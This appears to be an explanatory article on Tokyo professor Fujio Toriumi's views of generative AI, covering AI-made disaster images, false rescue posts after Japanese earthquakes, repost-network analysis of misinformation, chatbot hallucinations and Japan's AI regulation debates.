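# Fujio Toriumi on generative AI, deepfakes and fake images in Japan

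## Who is Fujio Toriumi, and what are the comments based on?

Fujio Toriumi (鳥海不二夫) is a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo who studies how information spreads on social media. This work is part of computational social science, which uses large digital records and simulation to study society. Toriumi also comments in the Japanese press on online rumours and, more recently, fake images and machine-written text.

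Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person or event falsely. For example, an AI picture of a real bridge collapsing is a deepfake if the bridge still stands, but an AI picture of an imaginary town is not. Researchers also distinguish misinformation, which is false information that people spread by mistake, from disinformation, which people spread on purpose. The same picture can be both if its maker posts it to deceive and someone else shares it believing it is real.

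Toriumi mostly studies how information spreads. 鳥海研究室, the Toriumi laboratory, lists projects on influencers who spread disinformation, false stories that circulate in several languages, and news recommendation. It lists none on telling a forged image from a real one. Toriumi's comments on deepfakes draw on expertise in audiences and networks, and much less on expertise in image analysis.

### Career and books

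Toriumi received a doctorate in engineering from the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2004 and joined Nagoya University's school of information science the same year. He moved to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor in 2012 and became a full professor in 2021. These dates come from the speakers' profiles in キム, 宍戸 and colleagues (2023), *座談会「AIと法」*, the transcript of a round table on AI and law that the university hosted in October 2023. He was also vice-president of Japan's society for computational social science and editor-in-chief at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence at the time.

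Toriumi's main books also move from AI to its social effects. A 2017 volume on "strong" and "weak" AI presents researchers' views on what artificial intelligence is. An introduction to computational social science followed in 2021. The 2022 book, on how to deal with digital space, has "information health" in its subtitle. The term refers to a proposal by Toriumi and the legal scholar Tatsuhiko Yamamoto that people should manage what they read as they manage what they eat.

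The University of Tokyo lists Toriumi as a professor in its Department of Systems Innovation. The largest change since 2023 is new funding for a project on "information well-being", which appears under Toriumi's name in a grant list from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, JST (2025). The project is part of ERATO, a programme that gives one researcher several teams to direct. According to JST's *戦略的創造研究推進事業における2025年度新規研究総括および研究領域の決定について* (2025), the announcement of that year's awards, the agency began with 8,813 candidates, invited 37 to propose a project and chose three. Each project runs for about five years and can spend up to 1.2 billion yen in direct costs.

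### How recommendation produces a filter bubble

Toriumi bases much of what he says about false information on the attention economy, a market in which online services earn money by holding people's attention, whatever the value of what they show.

Toriumi explained the consequences at the round table that キム and colleagues record. Information used to be scarce, but now there is far too much of it, so people need help choosing, and AI systems have taken over recommending. Those systems do not choose items for the reader's benefit. A newspaper, for example, earns more from advertising when visitors open more articles, so its software recommends whatever a visitor seems likely to open. People tend to click on what interests them rather than what they need to know, and they end up seeing only what has passed the filter. This narrow range of information is the filter bubble, and Toriumi said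 that people inside it are, in a sense, already being steered by AI.

Both sides benefit in the short term, so neither has much reason to change the arrangement. Readers see material they like and the service earns money, which Toriumi called a win-win relationship. The harm appears later. One person may stop seeing political news and get only celebrities and sport, while another may get dubious stories and slide into conspiracy theories.

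Toriumi offered this as reasoning, without measurements. Theoretical work partly supports it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a 2024 model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which a platform that maximizes engagement adjusts its algorithm to favor filter bubbles, which amplify misinformation. But the model treats the algorithm as an abstract policy, so it cannot identify which part of a real recommendation system causes the harm.

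There is also some evidence against the simple view that the profit motive causes filter bubbles, and part of it comes from Toriumi. Later in the same discussion, Toriumi said that music streaming listeners who play only their favourite songs tend to leave a service sooner, which gives the company a commercial reason to broaden their taste. 鳥海研究室 describes a news recommender that suggests related articles from outside a reader's usual interests, and reports that people read more widely and clicked more often. If commercial sites could repeat that result, the filter bubble would be due less to the profit motive itself than to companies measuring profit over too short a period.

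An echo chamber is a group in which people mostly meet opinions like their own. People can create one simply by choosing whom to follow, even without recommendation software. Toriumi is less critical of echo chambers than many commentators. When the moderator spoke of social media that would avoid becoming mere echo chambers, Toriumi objected that people with a rare hobby may have no fellow enthusiasts nearby but a great many across Japan, and that finding each other online protects them from isolation. Toriumi blamed the decline of neighbourhood ties largely on changes in society, and thought it unrealistic to try to restore them.

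### How to read a repost network

To find out whether such groups exist and how large they are, researchers need to see who shares what. On X, formerly Twitter, they usually look at reposts (once called "retweets"), which forward someone else's post to a user's own followers.

The researcher collects every post on a topic over a set period, along with the list of accounts that reposted each one. Each account becomes a point, and a link runs from the account that reposted to the account that wrote the original. *Identifying Stable Influencers* (2025) draws a link if one user reposted another at least once in a month. *Recurrent patterns of user behavior in different electoral campaigns* (2026), a study of two Spanish elections, also weights each link by the number of messages reposted. The network tends to form star shapes, each with a popular author at the centre, partly because Twitter's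 records named only the original author. If Aya writes a post, Ben reposts it and Chie reposts it from Ben, the network links both Ben and Chie directly to Aya.

Next, a clustering program looks for groups of accounts with many more links among themselves than chance would produce. Roughly, the accounts in each group keep sharing the same posts and other posts by the same authors. The researcher reads what each group has shared and labels the group.

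An invented example shows why this is useful. Suppose that in one week 50 posts appear on topic A and 50 on topic B. Only 300 accounts take an interest in A, but each reposts 40 of the 50 posts, for a total of 12,000 reposts. Topic B attracts 6,000 accounts, each of which reposts a single post, for a total of 6,000. By number of reposts, A looks twice as popular, although twenty times as many accounts reposted B. On the network, A appears as a tight cluster of 300 points, while B is spread over thousands.

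The 300 accounts that act together could be a paid campaign, a fan club or people who are sincerely angry. Someone has to look at the accounts themselves to find out which, because the network alone doesn't show it.

### What X's charges stopped

Toriumi's laboratory had turned this kind of analysis into tools for the public. Toriumi told キム and colleagues that the tools let Twitter users see how much they were surrounded by a particular set of people and whether the information reaching them was balanced. The tools could also show whether a topic that seemed to be gaining attention really was, or whether a small group was deliberately pushing it.

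All of these services stopped after Twitter became X. Toriumi said in October 2023 that restarting them would cost about 10 million yen a year, and that the laboratory was constantly looking for donations. The moderator asked whether a university could run the tools instead. Toriumi answered that a university had been running them, and that X had begun to charge research institutions as well. Toriumi also passed on a rumour that X did this because its owner, Elon Musk, wanted to build AI and feared that researchers with free data would build it too.

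The laboratory has not lost all access to X's data. Two of its 2026 papers use data collected through the API, X's official interface for programs. Ten million yen is also small compared with the new grant, whose ceiling works out at 240 million yen a year. But it is a serious obstacle for small research groups and local newspapers, the ones who might want to check a rumour on the day it spreads. Academic papers are no substitute for such quick checks, and one of the laboratory's two papers, dated October 2026, analyses posts from 2024. As long as X sets the price of its data, the company has a lot of influence over who can examine it.

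### The method in 2026

Neither paper deals with AI-made material, but between them they show how the group now measures the spread of claims and of moods.

In *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026), Seki, Murata and colleagues, including Toriumi, studied the scientifically unsupported claim that people vaccinated against COVID-19 "shed" substances that make others ill. They gathered 109,170 Japanese posts from 2024 containing the word for "shedding", and 478,089 reposts of them by 87,288 accounts.

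In this version of the method the points are posts, and two posts are linked if largely the same accounts reposted them. The measure is the Simpson coefficient. If U₁ and U₂ are the sets of accounts that reposted two posts, then

S = |U₁ ∩ U₂| / min(|U₁|, |U₂|)

or, in words, the number of accounts the two posts share, divided by the smaller of the two audiences. The team drew a link wherever S reached 0.3. In the invented example, each post on topic A has 240 reposters out of the same 300 accounts. Any two of those posts must share at least 180, which makes S at least 0.75, so all 50 posts join up. Posts on topic B share nobody, and none of them join.

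The real network had 15,423 posts and about 2.5 million links. A standard clustering program, the Louvain method, found 16 clusters, and the team merged those whose reposters overlapped by more than half. Two large clusters then held 96.6% of the posts. One had 2,464 posts, which denied shedding and used words such as "science" and "conspiracy". The other had 12,430 posts, many about harm and after-effects.

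So posts promoting the claim outnumbered denials about five to one over the year, but post counts didn't always reflect how many people were involved. Of the posts written in the first 20 days of October, when the season's routine vaccinations began, more came from the promoting cluster, but 20,765 accounts reposted from the denying cluster and 19,081 from the promoting one.

There are reasons for caution. Seki and colleagues note that a repost doesn't always mean agreement, since people also repost things to mock them. They cite earlier work showing that echo chambers appear more strongly in repost networks than in follower networks, so the choice of data itself sharpens the division. Under the study's threshold, a post reposted by only two or three accounts can be linked to another by a single shared account, so a few very active users could connect many minor posts. Commercial interests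 are another reason for caution. Seki and colleagues thank Meiji Seika Pharma, which sells one of the vaccines at issue, for its cooperation, and state that it had no role in the design, analysis or writing. Toriumi's ERATO project funded the work.

In the second paper, *Temporal Shifts and Causal Interactions of Emotions in Social and Mass Media*, Murata, Chujyo and Toriumi (2026) studied whether social media follows or leads the news. They looked at the 2024 rice shortage, which people in Japan nicknamed the "Reiwa Rice Riot" after the current imperial era, and collected 156,000 posts on X and 1,034 news articles from August and September of that year. They used a language model to score each text for eight emotions, including fear, anger and anticipation.

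Posts on X peaked in late August and news articles in early September. Fear was the strongest emotion in both at first, but anticipation later overtook it, and this shift also came earlier on X. The authors then calculated transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one series helps to predict another beyond what the second series' own past can predict. Over the two months, X helped to predict the news more than the news helped to predict X for all eight emotions. The effect was strongest for anger, disgust and fear. The monthly results were less uniform, and in September the news helped to predict sadness and surprise on X more than X helped to predict them in the news.

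The evidence that X changed before the news did is more convincing than the claim that X caused the change in the news. The emotion model identified the dominant emotion correctly about 75% of the time, and it was trained on tweets, so its scores for newspaper text are less certain. The data also cover only two months, which is a short period for calculating transfer entropy. Murata and colleagues accept that transfer entropy does not prove cause. For instance, a government announcement could have affected both, with X users reacting within minutes and newspapers a day or more later.

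## What happened after the Shizuoka floods and the Noto earthquake, and what did Toriumi say?

On 26 September 2022 a Twitter user posted three pictures they had made with AI, showing houses and streets under muddy water, and captioned them as drone photographs of the flooding in Shizuoka Prefecture. Typhoon No. 15, also known as Talas, had brought record rain and flooding to the prefecture two days earlier, and a 45-year-old man had died. The pictures got more than 5,600 retweets before people began to doubt them, according to *Is AI text-to-image technology blurring the lines between fact and fiction?*, a 2022 article for journalists. Some local reporters shared them too.

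The first doubts arose because the water seemed to flow unnaturally and a roofline looked warped. About 12 hours after posting the pictures, the user admitted underneath them that they came from an AI program, and apologised to people affected by the flood. In *靜岡假水災照片的警示*, an article for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, 馬麗昕 describes how the Japan Fact-check Center (JFC) examined the pictures. Its staff found odd reflections and lines, and streets with no cars or utility poles. The prefecture told them that some areas had flooded, but less deeply than shown, and that the water had already gone down. The JFC then typed "flood damage" and "Shizuoka" into Stable Diffusion, an image generator released that summer, and got similar pictures. Stable Diffusion could therefore have produced the fakes, although this doesn't prove that the user chose it.

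The user told the Yomiuri newspaper that making the pictures from those two keywords had taken less than a minute. Until then, the user had used the software to make pictures of food. They had expected people to spot the fakes by enlarging them, and said, "I never thought so many people would believe them to be real."

The original post was disinformation, even if the user made it on a whim, while most who passed it on were probably spreading misinformation. The pictures were quickly exposed as fake because they had visible flaws and the person who made them admitted it.

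### Counting false posts after the Noto earthquake

False posts were far more numerous after the Noto earthquake, and several groups tried to count them. The magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Ishikawa Prefecture on the afternoon of 1 January 2024. X later reported figures to the government for the main topics of false posts, which appear in 総務省's *災害時における偽・誤情報への対応* (2024), a column in the communications ministry's annual white paper. About 100,000 posts contained wording about an "artificial earthquake", meaning one set off deliberately. About 21,000 concerned requests for rescue, about 350 asked for donations to fake causes, and about 200 concerned gangs of thieves.

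Posts about an "artificial earthquake" included denials and warnings, so the 100,000 figure is not the number of people spreading a conspiracy theory. In *令和６年能登半島地震におけるデジタル空間の偽誤情報流通状況の報告*, a preliminary study, University of Tokyo researchers 澁谷 and 中里 (2024) point out that the phrase was also a trending topic on X for a time, which may have drawn in more posts.

Better evidence exists for the rescue requests. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) had a system called D-SUMM, which picked out reports of damage and danger from a tenth of all Japanese posts on X. 鳥澤 (2024), in *NICTにおける取り組み、検討のご紹介*, presented the institute's analysis to a ministry panel that April. The white paper compares the first 24 hours after Noto with the Kumamoto earthquake of 2016:

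| Posts in the D-SUMM sample | Kumamoto, 2016 | Noto, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All disaster reports | 19,095 | 16,739 |
| Requests for rescue | 573 | 1,091 |
| Rescue requests judged false | 1 | 104 |

The share of rescue requests judged false rose from about 0.2% to 9.5%. Since the sample covers a tenth of posts, the number of false requests on that first day may have been around 1,000. But more than 90% were not judged false, so most of the 21,000 rescue posts in X's figures were probably not hoaxes.

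NICT made these judgements without visiting the places. Its staff looked for addresses that did not exist and compared posts with press reports about hoaxes, and the institute warns that some judgements may be wrong. A careful hoaxer could easily pass the address check. In July 2024 police made the first arrest over false posts about the earthquake, and The Japan Times (2024) reported that the suspect, a resident of Saitama Prefecture, had copied an address in Wajima from a smartphone map. The suspect was believed to have made a dozen posts on the day of the earthquake, claiming that family members were trapped under a collapsed house, and admitted wanting a lot of responses.

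Such posts wasted rescuers' time. In some of the worst-hit areas, teams responded to false requests and found nobody in need, according to interviews in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025). *Disaster and Disinformation*, an article about a former NHK reporter's account of the subject, describes Ishikawa police sending out a crew after a post about a family trapped in a collapsed building.

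### Impression zombies and payment for views

澁谷 and 中里 found 3,938 suspected copies among posts on X after the Noto earthquake, built from 54 patterns of text. Accounts that the researchers judged not to belong to Japanese speakers posted 91.9% of the copies, but only about 17% of all X posts in their data.

Japanese users call accounts like these "impression zombies". An impression is one display of a post on someone's screen. Unseen Japan's *"Impression Zombies" Are Making Japanese Social Media Worse* describes them as mostly foreign accounts that fill the replies under popular posts and publish sensational material, hoping to go viral.

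In 2023, X began paying users according to how often people viewed their posts, as J-CAST ニュース's *「Twitterを返して」熊本地震の重要情報が埋もれるXがダメすぎ* (2026) explains. Under such a scheme, a user finds a post that is already attracting attention and republishes its text, either separately or as a reply where many people will see it. Copying takes almost no effort and no knowledge of Japanese. The payment doesn't depend on whether the post is true, so the user earns as much from a reader who doubts it as from one who believes it. Disasters suit this business because many people search for the same few words at once. The practice is a small-scale example of the attention economy, and the platform shares some of its earnings with the people who post.

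A copied rescue request can do harm even when the original was genuine. If 70 accounts repeat one family's plea, rescuers see what looks like 70 pleas and may keep seeing them after the family is safe. Because copies can repeat genuine requests, the 3,938 copies should not be counted as 3,938 invented stories.

J-CAST ニュース also blames other changes at X. The main display changed from chronological posts to a "For you" feed chosen by an algorithm, which works badly in emergencies because an old but popular post can push out a new and useful one. X also limited free access for automated accounts to 1,500 posts a month. Many accounts that had relayed disaster information, including a well-known earthquake warning bot, shut down. Toriumi's public tools stopped in the same period.

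It is unclear how much of the rise in false rescue requests is due to the payments. The timing fits, and it is hard to explain without money why people who apparently don't speak Japanese copied the posts. But the comparison between 2016 and 2024 can't separate the effect of the payments from that of the new feed or other changes in those eight years. People also made up stories before anyone paid them. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, a post claiming that a lion had escaped from the zoo got over 20,000 retweets, and the zoo received more than 100 calls, according to ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *SNSのウソ画像を見破る方法* (2026), a page on a personal website. The Shizuoka pictures also came a year before the payments. After the Kumamoto earthquake of July 2026, 日本ファクトチェックセンター's *熊本地震でも広がるオンライン詐欺* (2026) warned of fake donation appeals and of links to scam sites placed under prominent posts, which make money for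 fraudsters whether or not X pays anyone.

### How much of the Noto material was AI-made?

None of these counts separates AI-made posts from the rest, so we have no reliable percentage for AI's share. The examples that fact-checkers traced suggest that AI played a small role. One video of a supposed Noto tsunami showed the mudslide that hit the city of Atami in July 2021. 台灣事實查核中心's *【錯誤】網傳影片「日本海嘯畫面」?* (2024) found that someone had joined three clips and flipped them left to right, and that a TikTok account about natural disasters had posted the result two months before the earthquake. Another popular video used footage of the 2011 tsunami. Asia Business Daily's *"Artificial Earthquake Caused by the US"* relays a warning from the broadcaster NHK that some fake tsunami videos had passed a million views.

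Genuine footage also accompanied the false claim that the Noto earthquake was artificial. 台灣事實查核中心's *【錯誤】網傳影片「日本能登半島地震是人造的」?* (2024) established that the video showed the US Navy setting off 40,000 pounds of explosives near a new ship in 2021 to test whether it could withstand the shock. The explosion caused a magnitude 3.9 tremor. By the standard formula relating magnitude to energy, the Noto earthquake released roughly 350,000 times as much energy.

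Someone may have used a chatbot to write some of the false pleas, but nobody could tell from the text alone. Copying posts didn't require a chatbot, and neither did the hoax that led to the arrest. In its white paper, the ministry treated generative AI mainly as a future danger that would make convincing fake video easy to produce and could greatly increase the amount of false information.

### What Toriumi has said

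There is no known dated comment by Toriumi on the Shizuoka pictures, the Noto posts, or the disasters of 2025 and 2026. Some may exist, since Toriumi often comments in the press. But without a statement to quote, it would be wrong to credit Toriumi with the explanations above, some of which come from other researchers at the same university.

Toriumi has given a more general account of how false news spreads in *データから見るフェイクニュース* ("Fake news seen through data"), a set of undated slides on the communications ministry's website. The examples run to January 2021, so they predate the Shizuoka pictures. Toriumi names two causes, the media's role in spreading false news and human irrationality, and lists social division and conspiracy theories under the second.

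At 7 a.m. on 7 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Asahi newspaper reported that a hashtag meaning "escape from Tokyo" was spreading on Twitter, and warned that people who left could carry the virus to other regions. Toriumi counted 28 posts with the hashtag from 1 April until the article appeared, and 15,242 in the next 24 hours. Toriumi concluded that the hashtag had barely existed until the mass media spread it, and that by reporting an uproar that did not yet exist, the media had created it.

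The count shows convincingly that the hashtag was not popular before the article. It is weaker evidence that the article alone caused everything that followed, because the government declared a state of emergency in Tokyo the same day, which would have led people to talk about leaving anyway.

Toriumi's point about publicity also fits the way "artificial earthquake" trended after Noto, although Toriumi did not apply it to that case. But the earthquake theory differs from the hashtag in that believers were posting it before any newspaper took it up, and they keep bringing it back after new earthquakes.

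The slides list two causes but not payment, which X introduced later. Toriumi's October 2023 account of the attention economy comes closer to explaining impression zombies, but it didn't cover the effect of also paying the people who supply the material.

### The disasters of 2025 and 2026

The ministry's warning about AI video soon began to come true. After an earthquake off Aomori Prefecture in December 2025, fake news videos that appeared to be AI-made circulated on TikTok, according to Adnkronos' *Aomori Quake Disinformation Spreads on Social Media* (2025). They placed the epicentre in the north of Tokyo Bay and reported that a record tsunami had struck Miyagi Prefecture. Unlike the Shizuoka pictures, which only added false scenery to a real flood, such videos give a wrong location for the danger, and somebody might act on it. Old tsunami footage also circulated on TikTok with false dates.

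In April 2026, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off the Sanriku coast brought back an older kind of rumour. Jiji Press' *False Info Spreads on Social Media after Japan Quake* reported many posts calling the earthquake artificial, several of them blaming the Chikyu, a Japanese research ship that drills into the seabed.

On 28 July 2026, an earthquake in Kumamoto Prefecture reached 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, and an explosion damaged a shopping mall. The next day, *"외국인이 폭발물 설치했다"⋯日 구마모토 강진에 '가짜뉴스' 확산* (설, 2026) collected reports from NHK and the Yomiuri on false claims that spread online. One video, which had tens of thousands of views on YouTube, used AI to imitate a real broadcaster's news programme about the mall. Other users presented footage of a shopping mall from the Noto earthquake as new, and some claimed without evidence that foreigners had planted a bomb.

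Cruder posts reached many more people. A plea from someone supposedly buried alive, at an address that didn't exist, had over 300,000 views. A post with a map, whose author claimed to have predicted the earthquake, had 3.4 million. Jiji Press' *Expert Warns of Disinformation over Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026) reports that a post claiming the earthquake was artificial passed two million views in two days. Journalists picked these examples from different platforms, so they can't show what was typical, but they do show that a false claim can reach a large audience without a convincing video.

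The personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, summarising a report by the technology outlet ITmedia, also states that reused footage was more common after this earthquake than AI-made video. This is thin evidence, but it agrees with the individual cases. 木山 (2026), in *熊本地震でインドネシア人が食料を盗んだ動画?*, a JFC fact-check, examined real footage with a false caption that accused a group of Indonesians of stealing food meant for survivors. The people in the video were employees of the bread maker Fujipan, which had given them the food.

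Fakes about a particular person are easier to make with AI than with old footage, and the number of views is a poor measure of the harm they do. News On Japan's *Fake Images of Kumamoto Earthquake Spread Online* (2026) described a Hikawa resident whose photograph had appeared in the media after an interview. Someone then altered it, apparently with AI, and the resident felt that the result insulted everyone in the area. 정목희 (2026), in *지진 피해자 두 번 울린 AI 조작, 日 언론 "법적 대응"*, reported that a Mainichi newspaper photograph of the disaster had also been turned into an AI fake, and that a threat of legal action followed.

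After the Kumamoto earthquake, users also mistook footage that was probably genuine for fake. They asked AI systems whether videos from the scene were real, then cited the answers as proof that they were not. J-CAST ニュース considered this the most conspicuous feature of the episode. A resident who films a real fire may now have to persuade people that it happened, just when a quick response matters most.

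People have become somewhat more suspicious in general. 日本時事新聞's *地震後の投稿に「本物？」と疑うコメント1.7倍* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,800 YouTube comments written after earthquakes, which a ministry panel received in November 2026. In three earthquakes between 2016 and 2019, 3.89% of comments questioned the information or suggested it might be false. The share has since risen to 1.7 times that, or between 6% and 7%. Commenters are a small and vocal part of the audience, and the figure doesn't show whether they doubted the right videos. The ministry's 2024 white paper cites a survey by Shinichi Yamaguchi and colleagues in which 77.5% of people who had come across false rumours did not realise they had been deceived.

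## What does Toriumi say about AI-written text and about regulating AI?

Toriumi's fullest known statement on generative AI comes from the University of Tokyo round table of 18 October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. No known later statement confirms or changes it, so Toriumi may think differently now. At the round table, Toriumi answered questions as they came and presented no data.

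### Language models and knowledge models

The moderator, the philosopher Takahiro Nakajima, asked whether AI systems would get worse over time. They learn from text on the internet, and some of what they write is false, so errors could accumulate if later systems learn from their output.

According to キム and colleagues, Toriumi replied that ChatGPT is strictly a model of language, not of knowledge. When it gives a false answer in good Japanese, the answer is wrong as knowledge but not as language, so the mistake lies in how people use it. Toriumi admitted that the mistake is natural, because the answers are mostly right, which nobody had expected, and people come to believe them blindly when they shouldn't. A model built to hold knowledge would raise separate problems, which Toriumi did not go into.

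The distinction comes from how developers train these systems. A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. Both "Canberra" and "Sydney" fit grammatically after "The capital of Australia is", and Sydney comes up often in writing about Australia, so a model can produce a well-formed sentence that names the wrong city. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations.

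Noriko Arai of Japan's National Institute of Informatics describes ChatGPT in much the same way. In *生成AIの教育に及ぼす影響について* (2024), slides on the education ministry's website, Arai writes that ChatGPT aims to produce plausible text and that facts are a by-product. One example is its answer to a question from the University of Tokyo's 2022 entrance examination. The answer scored zero, and every century in it was wrong. According to the answer, Babur conquered Turkestan in the 13th century, but he lived in the 16th and conquered northern India.

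But Toriumi's advice is hard to follow if Arai is right that almost nobody will notice a hallucination except a skilled reader who knows how to check facts and is an expert in the subject. Even some professional training may not be enough. 山下 (2026), in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*, describes a study by researchers at Lille University Hospital in France and elsewhere, in which 44% of trainee doctors believed in a disease that an AI system had made up.

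It is also odd to call it misuse when people ask a chatbot for facts, since companies sell chatbots partly for that purpose. After the Kumamoto earthquake of July 2026, people asked AI systems whether videos of the damage were real. Toriumi described the ChatGPT of 2023 well, but blaming users places too little responsibility on developers.

Toriumi uses ChatGPT in a safer way. When there are many papers to read or review, Toriumi has it summarise them all before starting. The original papers are at hand, so a reader can check the summaries against them. This does not answer Nakajima's question, though, because false text online may leave a model's grammar unharmed but still make the facts that most people want from it less reliable.

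### The case against bans

Nakajima also raised the objections of Kuniyoshi Sakai, a University of Tokyo neuroscientist who studies language. Sakai opposes generative AI in education and had written about people who took their own lives after talking with AI systems. He and Toriumi had both contributed to the 2023 proposal on information health.

Toriumi accepted that AI would cause trouble in schools in the short term, because nobody had designed them with it in mind. But Toriumi argued that over ten, twenty or a hundred years, an education that ignored an everyday technology would also cause problems. Teachers had once had a similar worry, that students would copy their reports from Wikipedia.

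Toriumi called it unfortunate that AI had become one of many possible triggers for deaths among chatbot users, but thought it wrong to conclude that the technology was bad. Toriumi said that people do not ban cars every time there is a traffic accident, but that it would be a concern if tens of thousands of people a year died after using chatbots. Toriumi thought society might eventually keep children away from generative AI and let adults use it at their own risk, with warnings.

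The comparison with cars is an argument against a total ban but not against regulation, since drivers need licences and insurance, and manufacturers have to meet safety standards. "Tens of thousands" is also a strangely high threshold, given that road accidents killed about 2,700 people in Japan in 2023 and the government still works to reduce the number.

Nakajima brought up Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. The service returned about four weeks later. Toriumi said that if the ban had continued, a wide gap would have opened between people who could use AI well and people who couldn't. He may be right, but the ban also got OpenAI to add an age check and give users more control over their data before the service came back, so a short ban can be a way to bargain with a company.

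Toriumi also objected to a uniform ban on using news articles to train AI. News organisations had called for limits on this use, and one recent statement refused it altogether. Toriumi understood why publishers disliked software that nearly copied their work, but said that the purpose of training is to make a model more capable, not to reproduce articles.

### Sakai's own argument

Sakai has since set out the opposing case more fully in *脳を変える教養、AIに変えさせない教養* (2025), the slides for a lecture. Sakai argues that people use AI to make things easier, excuse this as efficiency, and stop using their brains. Sakai considers this fatal in education and creative work, and also fears that readers and writers will lose trust in each other. The remedy Sakai proposes is to regulate AI and return to reading.

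In November 2026 Sakai called for a total ban on AI in education. 文春オンライン's *言語脳科学の第一人者・酒井東大教授が警鐘「青少年のAI使用を全面禁止せよ」* (2026) reports that Sakai's students ask AI first when they get an assignment, and that some have handed in its text as their own. Since 2023 Sakai has replaced written reports with exams taken without digital devices. Sakai argues that handing over the work of thinking in words hinders brain development, and compares promoting AI to pupils with a "reckless human experiment". Since May 2025 the Tokyo education board, by contrast, has run an AI service for all the schools it operates.

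The two professors agree more than it first seems. Sakai grants that adults who trained their brains before AI may use it at their own risk, and Toriumi thought that society might decide to keep children away from it. They disagree mainly about students, and about whether a young person loses more by using AI or by never learning to use it. Sakai's account of students is good evidence that they take shortcuts, but it doesn't show lasting harm to the brain. Showing that would require comparing similar students with and without AI over several years.

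Toriumi's forecast that education would adapt has held up so far. *AI時代の「考える力」* (2026), a feature for high-school teachers, reports that Japanese universities first saw generative AI as a threat, and describes a growing view that it can bring out people's abilities if they use it well. But universities can adopt a technology without their students learning more from it, and schools adopted many earlier technologies that did little good.

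### Whether people can trust a machine

Kim Hang, a historian of political thought at Yonsei University in South Korea, doubted at the round table that AI could replace doctors or lawyers. Kim thought patients and clients rely on more than skill. Even if a lawyer loses the case, the client can trust that a professional took it seriously, and Kim thought that trust required a person.

Toriumi argued that people use what they can trust, whether or not it is AI. At airports, machines compare travellers' faces with their passports, and Toriumi said nobody wants a human to do it instead or worries that the machine will mistake them for a criminal. Likewise, Toriumi thought that if an AI-written paper contains a real discovery, it should not matter who wrote it. The AI would not be an author, because it has no legal personality, but researchers would state that they had used it.

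The airport gate is a favourable example because it does one narrow job, its operators can measure how often it fails, and an officer is there to help if it does. A chatbot answers questions on any subject, and its user often has no way to find out which answers are wrong. George Shishido, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Tokyo, suggested that trusting a system might differ from relying on a professional. By Toriumi's own standard, people should trust a chatbot only for tasks on which somebody has shown it to be reliable.

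### Toriumi, Shishido and Yamaguchi on the law

Nakajima pointed out that the public has no say in how companies design AI, and asked whether experts therefore had more responsibility. Toriumi answered that the law should impose limits where needed, as the European Union was doing. He said politicians as well as experts would decide on these limits, so the public would have some influence.

Later, in a discussion of copyright, Toriumi said that people's sense of what is acceptable would change once AI-made pictures became normal, and warned that rules written in a hurry could break down in less than five or ten years. Okada's *法制度の観点を中心とした論点整理ペーパー* (2023), a paper for the government's AI Strategy Council, also notes that rules quickly become outdated in a fast-moving field. But Okada adds that binding law can protect people's rights and make business more predictable, and should remain an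 option. The risk of outdated rules is perhaps a better reason to review laws regularly than to delay passing them.

Shishido started from the question of who is responsible for the damage. One approach, Shishido told the round table, is to treat AI as a tool, so that people are always responsible, whether the developer, the company that uses it, an employee or another user. The law already has rules for someone who acts through an agent, and lawyers could extend them. Shishido worried that a town hall might refuse someone a benefit and be able to explain only that the AI decided it.

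In *「AIのリスク」と制度的対応についての意見* (2024), Shishido doubted that a single "AI law" would be enough, because Japan still had too little experience with AI and any general rule was likely to be too strict or too lax. Shishido preferred to consider specific situations and divide the duties among developers, providers and users, often by changing the laws that already govern each industry. This offers a practical way to act on Toriumi's general warning, since a legislature can revise a rule about medical software without revising all of AI law.

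Shinichi Yamaguchi, an economist who studies false information, argued for minimal regulation in *議論用資料* (2023), slides for the same council that used the Shizuoka pictures as an example. Yamaguchi argued that a ban would discourage good uses without stopping bad ones, which would move somewhere harder to see, and that the authorities should instead enforce existing law as strictly as possible. Yamaguchi also wanted tools for detecting AI-made material that anyone could use, and was open to special rules for disasters and elections after careful thought. By July 2026 Yamaguchi was writing about "institutional measures" against election manipulation in an article for 東洋経済オンライン, citing signs of foreign interference in the 2025 upper house election. This may not be a change of mind, since Yamaguchi was already open to special rules for elections in 2023.

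Others wanted the law to do more. *生成 AI のあり方に関する共同提言* (2024), a joint proposal on the website of the telecoms company NTT, warned that people could not yet fully control generative AI and that it might damage trust throughout society. The proposal called for both technical and legal restraints on the technology. Like Toriumi, it recommended using AI for summaries because they are fairly easy to check.

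### The 2025 AI law

The Japan Times (2024) reported that in May 2024 the government was planning guidelines for lower-risk developers and users and considering legislation for the rest. The law that parliament passed on 28 May 2025 is much closer to guidelines. Its title describes it as an act to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technology. It creates a headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. Businesses that use AI must cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no fines.

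The act doesn't ban deepfakes or require anyone to label them. If someone misuses AI in a way that violates people's rights, the government is to study the case and can then give guidance and advice. Anyone who repeated the Shizuoka hoax today would face no penalty under this law.

Other laws can still apply. Police made Japan's first arrests for selling AI-generated pornography in 2025, according to *Confronting Deepfakes* (2025), a notice from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ). Neither those arrests nor the one over false rescue requests after the Noto earthquake depended on a law about AI. This is the strict use of existing law that Yamaguchi recommended. It works best when a fake fits an existing offence and the police can find its maker. Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide for lawyers, reports no AI-specific rules for unsafe or defective AI systems.

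A law this light is unlikely to break down in the way Toriumi feared, because it leaves most of the detail to guidelines that officials can rewrite. Critics think it is too light. The Yomiuri Shimbun argued in an October 2025 editorial, *Aren't AI risks being downplayed too much?*, that the government would not win the public's understanding if it played down the risks.

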